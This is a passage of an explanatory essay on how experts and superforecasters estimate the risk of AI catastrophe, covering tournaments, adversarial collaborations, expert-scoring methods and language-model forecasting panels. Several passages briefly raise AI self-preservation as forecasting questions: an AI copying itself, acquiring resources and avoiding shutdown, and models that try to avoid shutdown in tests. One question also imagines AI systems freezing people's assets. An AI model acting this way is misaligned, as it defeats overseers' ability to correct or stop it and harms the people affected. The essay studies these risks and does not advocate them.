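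The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A bonus due in 2100 would be too distant to motivate anyone, so for the long-range risks they rewarded participants for closely predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The published estimates of extinction are mainly participants' own beliefs, for which they received no reward.

These are the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

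| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The experts weren't more pessimistic about everything. In the last row, where there is a long record to consult, the two groups agreed on a probability of 1 in 25,000. Their forecasts were also fairly close on several questions about AI progress. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

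The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds about the risks, even among the most active participants. Karger did find some convergence on the risk of extinction, both from AI and from all causes. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts lowered their estimate, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

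Even that movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger mentions that AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which could have reassured the experts. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, and this can lower a median without anybody changing their mind. If five experts gave 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median would be 6%. If the two most worried left, the median would fall to 3%. Karger thinks the people who left would not have updated much anyway, but he agrees that the dropouts are a big problem for measuring changes of belief, and he doesn't put much weight on the narrowing.

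The quality of the arguments was uneven. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on the risk estimates in a book by Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*. A superforecaster objected that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they argued without resolving it. In vetting terms, the superforecaster had challenged the source's reliability, which is reasonable for somebody else's p(doom). But the team had no rule for deciding who was right, so the expert could keep relying on the book while the superforecaster ignored it.

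Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Another wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth, and doubted that comment threads would allow that. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debate more structure.

The prizes may also have encouraged the wrong behaviour. Participants who want to persuade others have a reason to present their sources at their strongest, and no prize rewarded them for discarding a source of their own. The tournament had many participants arguing for their views but, unlike a SSHAC study, no impartial team to evaluate those arguments.

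Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

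This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone who believes that AI will be safe until it surpasses human abilities, and very dangerous afterwards, would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimation is harder to explain otherwise, although people on all sides of many questions overestimate how common their own opinions are.

A side experiment found something that moved estimates far more than four months of argument. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median was 2%. They then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. (Being killed by lightning, at about 1 in 300,000, is the kind of event Karger uses as an example.)

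The list contained no information about AI. Perhaps it helped people express a belief that had been below 2% all along, or perhaps it merely anchored them to tiny numbers. When the organisers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people picked the lowest one remaining. The effect is probably smaller on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had tested this. If the effect on them isn't zero, two people could vet their evidence perfectly, agree about all of it, and still give very different numbers.

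### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people, one subject and more structure. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned experts.

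The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

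| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement.

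Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the researchers took as moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to misunderstanding or lack of effort. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

They might have expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She thinks that some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to her present estimate:

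0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

Of the short-range cruxes the groups could think of, one of the best for bringing them together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, removing about a twentieth of their disagreement.

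The sceptics' figures for this question show why. Karger says they gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, so the sceptics would treat the finding as strong evidence. They would still end at only 1% because they started so low. A concerned participant who started at 25% and applied the same ratio would go to 77%. The two would agree on the strength of the evidence, but the gap between their estimates would triple. If no such finding came, the sceptics' estimate would slip only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. Most of the expected narrowing presumably comes from the concerned group, who would lower their estimates if years passed without such a finding.

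The researchers also compared the groups' long-run expectations and found a good deal of agreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the probability that AI would cause something very bad within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. But the groups disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

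The sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 30% on the thousand-year question, which covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. It counted the death of half of humanity, or average well-being below 4 out of 10, as well as extinction. The medians don't show how much each change contributed, so they don't establish that the dispute is only about timing. Sceptics also didn't regard a small probability as reassuring, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

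The last explanation is a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, and the researchers found signs of one. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

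The researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the sample didn't represent AI experts or forecasters in general. People with extreme and settled opinions are probably harder to persuade than most. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That may be sensible if peers would only change their minds for a good reason, but it could also mean that members of each group were waiting for one another to do so first.

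### An evening at Harvard

People's views clearly moved in one direction in only one of these studies, and it had the least searching debate. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligence would kill us all. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event.

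The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the survey offered only seven ranges and most people stayed where they were. Of the 35 who moved, 29 went up and six went down, and the mean rose by about six percentage points. Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
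|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row reflects just two people changing their answers, but the overall pattern fits Bayes' rule. When someone has already taken an argument into account, hearing it again should have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should change newcomers' estimates but not experts'. This makes the stubbornness in the institute's two projects look a little less irrational, at least for people who had been reading about AI risk for years.

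Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, comparing the hypothesis that people who changed their minds were more likely to move up than down with the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely. This shows that the event changed people's answers, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous or that the answers became more accurate. Some people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also self-selected, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people there.

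People also became more confident, and their mean rating rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The increase was largest among those who had known only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but Oskamp's psychologists also grew more confident without becoming more accurate. A second audience that heard an equally able speaker argue the opposite would have helped to distinguish these two interpretations. If that audience had moved down by six points and also become more confident, we would know that an hour of argument can move people either way.

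### Different priors or unvetted evidence

None of the three AI studies can show whether challenging evidence improves estimates of catastrophe, because they lack almost everything such a test would need.

| Study | What happened to doubtful sources | Comparison group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH trial | Analysts rated them and were supposed to remove uninformative ones | Analysts who did not use ACH | Accuracy and coherence |
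| Persuasion tournament | Participants discussed them | None that skipped the debate | Movement on long-range risks, accuracy on short-range questions |
| Adversarial collaboration | Participants discussed them | None | Movement |
| Harvard event | A moderator raised objections | None | Movement and confidence |

The short-range questions don't help much, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk. There also doesn't seem to be a controlled trial of how vetting the evidence affects estimates of AI catastrophe. The argument is therefore over what it means that well-informed people discussed the evidence for weeks and still disagreed.

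Someone who thinks that vetting only filters the evidence can argue that the disagreement comes from the experts' priors. The two camps understood each other's arguments and expected similar progress in AI, and most of their disagreement would have remained whatever they learned by 2030. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Beliefs that extend across such different subjects can't come mainly from evidence about AI, so discarding some of that evidence would leave them in place. Karger offers another explanation, that AI might make the other risks worse. Evidence about AI would then affect the estimates for all of them.

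A supporter of vetting can answer that the participants never vetted their evidence. None of them had to list their sources, accept a rule for judging them, or give a second estimate without the sources that failed. The exchange about Ord's book is typical of what they did instead. If biased assimilation led each side to find faults mainly in the other's sources, free discussion would have left both sides where they started, whereas a procedure with fixed rules might have changed their estimates.

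The supporter's stronger argument is that part of each worldview looks like a prior that vetting can't change but is actually old evidence that nobody has examined for a while. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the worldviews as starting points, but "more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones" and "the world usually changes slowly" are both historical analogies. Both could have gone on Dana and Eli's list. A panel could ask how often each pattern held, whether anyone chose the cases after seeing how they ended, and whether software resembles a species at all.

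But examining the evidence might not bring the camps together. The sceptics distrust arguments with several steps, so they would discard most of the conceptual arguments, as Dana did, while the concerned participants would keep them, as Eli did. To decide whether to keep them, a panel would need to know how often such arguments have been right about new technologies, and nobody has good figures.

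The priors explanation seems better for the adversarial collaboration, because eighty hours is a long time and, by the sceptics' own numbers, even strong evidence would leave them near 1%. It is weaker for the tournament, where the debate was loose and many of the experts left. The ACH trial is a problem for supporters of vetting whichever explanation is right, because its analysts judged the evidence better and it didn't help them.

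A better experiment could randomly assign experts either to discuss a fixed list of sources or to vet it by an agreed rule. Both groups would then estimate the probability of catastrophe and forecast AI developments over the next year or two. The near-term forecasts would show whether vetting improved accuracy. The vetting group would also estimate the probability of catastrophe again with the discarded sources restored. If an expert discarded most of the sources she had cited and her estimate stayed at 20%, she would at least learn that it had never depended on them.

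## Can calibration be measured for an event that has not happened?

An experiment like that would score experts on their forecasts of what AI does over the next year or two and treat the score as a guide to their estimates of catastrophe, which nobody can score directly. Reactor engineers faced a similar difficulty in 1975, when the NRC's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller failures that people could observe. This method is harder to apply to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, while general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings that nobody can bound in the same way. They list the validation of AI risk models among the field's unsolved problems.

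Forecasters have tried several other substitutes. Each measures something real, but inferring the probability of catastrophe from it requires a further assumption.

### Seed questions and Cooke's model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of scoring experts whose real predictions can't be checked yet. Organisers mix in seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers already know or soon will. In a study of future sea levels, a seed question might ask how much ice Greenland lost last year. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a low figure that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

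If her figures are right, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low figure, 45% between the low figure and the median, 45% between the median and the high figure, and 5% above. Write pᵢ for these expected shares and sᵢ for the actual shares over N seed questions. The mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as she did by luck. Organisers calculate it from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), unlike the calibration error in the Brier score, where lower is better.

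An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative she is:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that the i-th of her four intervals covers. Narrower ranges give a higher score. Her weight in the combined estimate is this score multiplied by her calibration score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

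Three hypothetical experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To simplify the arithmetic, each expert gives the same range for every question, with a median of 50.

| Expert | Range | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 30 to 70 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 95% |
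| Ivo | 45 to 55 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.025 | 0% |
| Jo | 10 to 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5% |

Half of the correct answers fell outside Ivo's ranges, when only a tenth should have. Without the cut-off, he would still get slightly more weight than Jo because his ranges are so narrow. The cut-off discards experts much as vetting discards sources, but it is based on a measured score.

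The method has a good record overall. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke took 33 studies that had used it, set weights from most of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration with information. (Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had earlier found no clear advantage in a smaller set of studies.) The gain came from information, which roughly doubled. The weighted combination's calibration score was only about three-quarters of what equal weights achieved, so a plain average of the experts did better on calibration alone.

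Weighting may also change little in practice. In a 2019 study, 22 ice-sheet experts used Cooke's protocol to estimate future sea-level rise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the study in *Scalable Delphi* and reported that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equal-weighted one.

Organisers could easily write seed questions about AI, such as how often a new model tried to avoid shutdown in a test that its developer hasn't published yet. But the answers may reveal little about how well an expert can estimate the probability of catastrophe, because they test knowledge of today's models, which can't yet kill a tenth of humanity. Seed questions about melting ice are more informative because last year's melting and the next century's follow the same physics, so an expert who knows about one probably knows something about the other.

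The scores also don't test how an expert distributes probability beyond her high figure, which is where a 1% chance of AI catastrophe falls. The seed questions test only how often the truth lands above that figure, so they can't show whether she should have said 1% or 0.1%. Ten questions are also too few to detect moderate overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges miss three answers out of ten, with one below and two above, can still get a calibration score of about 0.31, far above the cut-off.

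### How forecasters did on questions that resolved

Short-range forecasts avoid one of these problems, because experts have to predict events that have not happened yet. The 2022 persuasion tournament included both questions about extinction and shorter-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

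Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (mathematics problems, exam questions across many subjects, and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
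|---|---|---|
| Result on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' figures. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but one burst of progress in language models could have produced all four results. Multiplying therefore double counts the evidence, an error that vetting is supposed to catch, and the fair ratio is much smaller.

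The experts' lead in accuracy also disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists and were more accurate only where that progress happened. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight, since specialists may simply be optimistic about their own technology.

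Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between its best and worst groups of participants, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical individual didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

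Predicting "no change" does well on this test because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who always makes that prediction will score well until a large change occurs, so the test is a questionable guide to forecasts of unprecedented change.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the nearer questions would show whose estimates of extinction to trust. When it split participants into four groups by accuracy, their views on long-range risks showed no consistent pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. A strong relationship looks unlikely, but the study could have missed a weak one. With about 170 people, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, and scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

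The institute's later panel of AI experts also underestimated AI progress. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

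In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These are individual results, and outcomes should exceed a median forecast half the time, but the misses keep going in the same direction.

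Forecasters who expected powerful AI too late should probably raise their estimates of catastrophe, since those estimates depend partly on how soon it arrives. How much they should raise them depends on how dangerous they think it will be once it is here. A post that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives figures from a follow-up survey in which tournament participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070.

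| Probability of extinction by AI by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2% | 0.225% |
| Such AI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

If fast progress convinced every superforecaster that such AI was certain by 2070, their median would rise to about 1%, a sixth of the experts' figure on the same assumption. Benchmark results can correct a forecaster's view of how fast AI is progressing, but they provide little evidence about the remaining gap between the groups, and forecasting them accurately doesn't show which group has judged the danger correctly.

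### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The persuasion tournament's rewards for predicting other participants' long-range estimates are based on reciprocal scoring. In its simplest form, organisers randomly split accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median estimate. They can then pay out within days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) traces the idea to Keynes' beauty contest, a thought experiment in which people win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick.

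The hope is that the best way to predict a group of careful forecasters is to work out the right answer, because they will be doing that too. Karger and his co-authors recognise that teams could also win by colluding or by all making the same lazy guess, so the rules have to make those strategies impractical, for instance by keeping the teams apart. They recommend treating the scores warily until the scores prove useful, for example by predicting results that people can check. They also report that reciprocal scores correlate with ordinary accuracy on short-range questions.

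Nobody knows whether this holds for long-range forecasts. The scheme also rewards forecasters for a mistake they all share, which matters for forecasts of catastrophe. If the right figure is 10% and the other team's median is 3%, a forecaster who submits 10% has a squared error of 0.0049, while one who submits 3% has an error of zero. An expert with a good argument that her colleagues haven't heard therefore has an incentive to keep it to herself and predict what they will say without it.

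In the tournament, participants gave their own estimates as well as predictions of other people's. Those who predicted best tended to be less worried:

| Median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 | Everyone | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

The experts' top fifth was only five people, which is weak support for the hopeful reading that people who understand others' reasoning are better forecasters and that the risk is low. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than the skill the organisers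 wanted to measure.

The questions can also confuse readers, who may mistake the share of colleagues an expert expects to choose a scenario for the probability she gives it. An expert who expects 30% of her colleagues to choose a scenario may herself think it almost certain. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its launch report on the expert panel after an error of interpretation involving such a question.

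Reciprocal scoring would be a particularly bad way to test vetting. After a day of going through the evidence together, panelists would know one another's views much better and so predict them better, whether or not their own estimates had improved. The organisers would at least need to have panelists predict the estimates of a group that hadn't taken part.

### Questions that would change experts' minds

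Forecasters who rely on near-term questions can at least choose ones that bear on the catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding such questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that runs from possible events in the next few decades to an outcome, with probabilities on the branches. In this study, the outcome was that AI helps reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

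The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change that probability, and gave a new estimate for each event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5% of its adults from voting.

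Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move them. An informative question has to do well on both. An event that would terrify everyone tells us little in expectation if it almost certainly won't happen. A simple measure in the same spirit, based on the Brier score, is the share of a person's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove:

share = Σ P(answer) × (new estimate − old estimate)² / [old estimate × (1 − old estimate)]

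Take the concerned participant from the adversarial collaboration, who would go from 25% to 6.2% after a reassuring event with a 20% chance, and to 29.7% otherwise. Her share is

(0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047²) / (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.047

so a fairly good question would remove about 5% of her uncertainty.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question. The interview questions for 2050 to 2070 were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

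The comparison slightly favors the interview questions, because people don't choose popular platform questions for what they reveal about extinction. The ninefold gain is also small in absolute terms. The best interview question removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the best platform question removed 0.28%. That interview question asks whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, so we would learn much from it only if that happened.

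All these figures come from forecasters' predictions of how they would react, often made in under a minute. Someone who expects to go from 1% to 10% after a disaster might find reasons not to when it happens, just as people find reasons to dismiss unwelcome studies. As the questions resolve, organisers can check whether forecasters change their probabilities as they predicted, and can also score their forecasts of the events themselves.

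But the links to extinction will never be scored against a result. If assets are frozen and an expert moves from 10% to 20%, as she said she would, 20% may still be far too high or too low. A tree could be perfectly calibrated at every branch up to 2030 and still be badly wrong about the last one. In vetting, a tree is probably most useful for showing where two experts disagree, so that a panel can spend its time on sources about that branch.

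### Panels of language models

Human experts can't forecast the same question twice without remembering their first forecast, but language models can. Lorenz and Fritz took advantage of this by running the Delphi method with models in every role. Five copies of one model, each told to act as a different specialist, replaced the experts, and another copy replaced the organisers.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested such panels on problems with known answers, much like Cooke's seed questions. They took three sets of security tasks on which other researchers had measured the success rates of AI agents, hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. The estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by about five percentage points on average and correlated with the measured rates at between 0.91 and 0.98.

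Then they removed information. With the names of the agents and descriptions of the tasks withheld, a panel saw only numbers.

| Set of tasks | Correlation with numbers only | Correlation with full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

These correlations compare agents within the same type of task, which is why BountyBench's correlation is lower here than in the overall results. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, but task descriptions hardly helped.

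Even a sensible guesser could produce the negative correlations. If three agents score 10%, 50% and 90%, and someone guesses each hidden score from the average of the other two, she will guess 70%, 50% and 30%. Her guesses are in reverse order because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. So the panels had no useful information without the names, as we would expect if their accuracy depended on evidence.

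This is the nearest thing to an experiment on discarding sources in AI risk estimation, but it doesn't directly test vetting. Lorenz and Fritz removed the most useful information, whereas vetting is supposed to remove the least useful. Their finding that removing good evidence does great damage is unsurprising, but it should still caution panels that discard sources freely. The most valuable evidence here was a list of names, which a vetter worried about the prestige of famous laboratories might have hidden.

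The study also shows how few checks are available for such estimates. GPT-5.1's estimates of how much AI would help criminals write malware were within five percentage points, on average, of those from one human group at the IDEA workshop, but the two human groups were nearly 17 points apart, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. On the ice-sheet questions, the two models' medians for 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They call this refining the estimates, and it may be, but the new medians are better only if the seas rise less than the earlier medians implied.

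The panelists' stated uncertainty was less reliable than their estimates. Their plausible ranges contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. Discussion also brought their estimates closer together than it should have. In one of the cybersecurity studies, copies of the same model with different roles started 2.4 points apart and ended 0.5 apart, while different models started 4.8 apart and ended 4.4 apart. A panel made up of one model can therefore agree when another model would disagree.

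The best AI forecasters are now very good at ordinary questions. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts expect gradual improvement.

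### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet used any of these methods to compare vetted with unvetted evidence. The experiment outlined earlier, which randomly assigns experts to vet or discuss the same sources, could make that comparison with a few additions. The sources should bear on fast and slow progress as well as on catastrophe, so that vetting could affect the near-term forecasts. A third group should read the sources without vetting or discussing them, to show whether a day of either helps.

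Comparing vetting with discussion matters most, because a day of hard thinking of any kind might help. Everyone would then privately forecast perhaps 40 AI developments over the next 18 months, such as test results, incidents, laws and company decisions. Finally, they would estimate the probability that, by 2050, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

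The size of the experiment depends on how much difference vetting makes and how much people vary. Assume that it improves the average Brier score by 0.02 and that people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 / 0.02)² ≈ 142 people

or 426 in all. The whole persuasion tournament had 89 experts. An improvement of 0.02 is about half of what Koriat's volunteers achieved on quiz questions by listing reasons, so it isn't a timid assumption. If the true improvement is 0.01, each group needs four times as many people.

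Working in groups increases the number of participants needed. People who have argued together for a day end up with similar forecasts, so six of them supply less information than six strangers. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between discussion groups of six, the number needed rises by half, to about 213 people per arm. Organisers can reduce it by scoring everyone on a different set of questions beforehand and adjusting for those scores. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number needed.

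Adding participants can't fix a poor choice of questions. Everyone forecasts the same events, and many of those events depend on how fast AI improves. If vetting makes people expect slower progress, the vetting group will score better if progress is slow that year and worse if it is fast. The organisers should therefore include questions that have little to do with the speed of progress, repeat the experiment in another year, and report calibration and resolution separately.

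Developers could first test the effect of vetting on language models, using questions about past events. The Hindustan Times article describes how developers can give an AI forecaster only the information available before some past date, change its instructions, and see how its forecasts would have scored. They could run the same questions with all the sources, with the weak ones removed, and with the weak ones present but marked as discarded. The difference in scores between the last two would show how much harm comes from failing to ignore the discarded sources. The effect on humans might be different, and the developers would have to make sure that the model hadn't learned the answers in training.

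The human experiment could come out in several ways, and some would be more useful than others.

| Near-term forecasts after vetting | Estimates of catastrophe after vetting | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Different | Some reason to prefer the vetted estimates, if the skill carries over |
| More accurate | Unchanged | Vetting helps with AI forecasts, but estimates of catastrophe depend on something else |
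| No more accurate | Different | Vetting moves the estimates for no demonstrated benefit |
| No more accurate | Unchanged | Little reason to spend the day on it |

The experiment can't test the condition in the top row. Its forty near-term questions would show whether vetting helps people judge events that happen fairly often, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt concerns rare events with no comparable past cases. The vetting group might forecast the next 18 months of AI very well and still agree on a 2% chance of catastrophe when 20% would have been right, and the experiment's results would not reveal the error.
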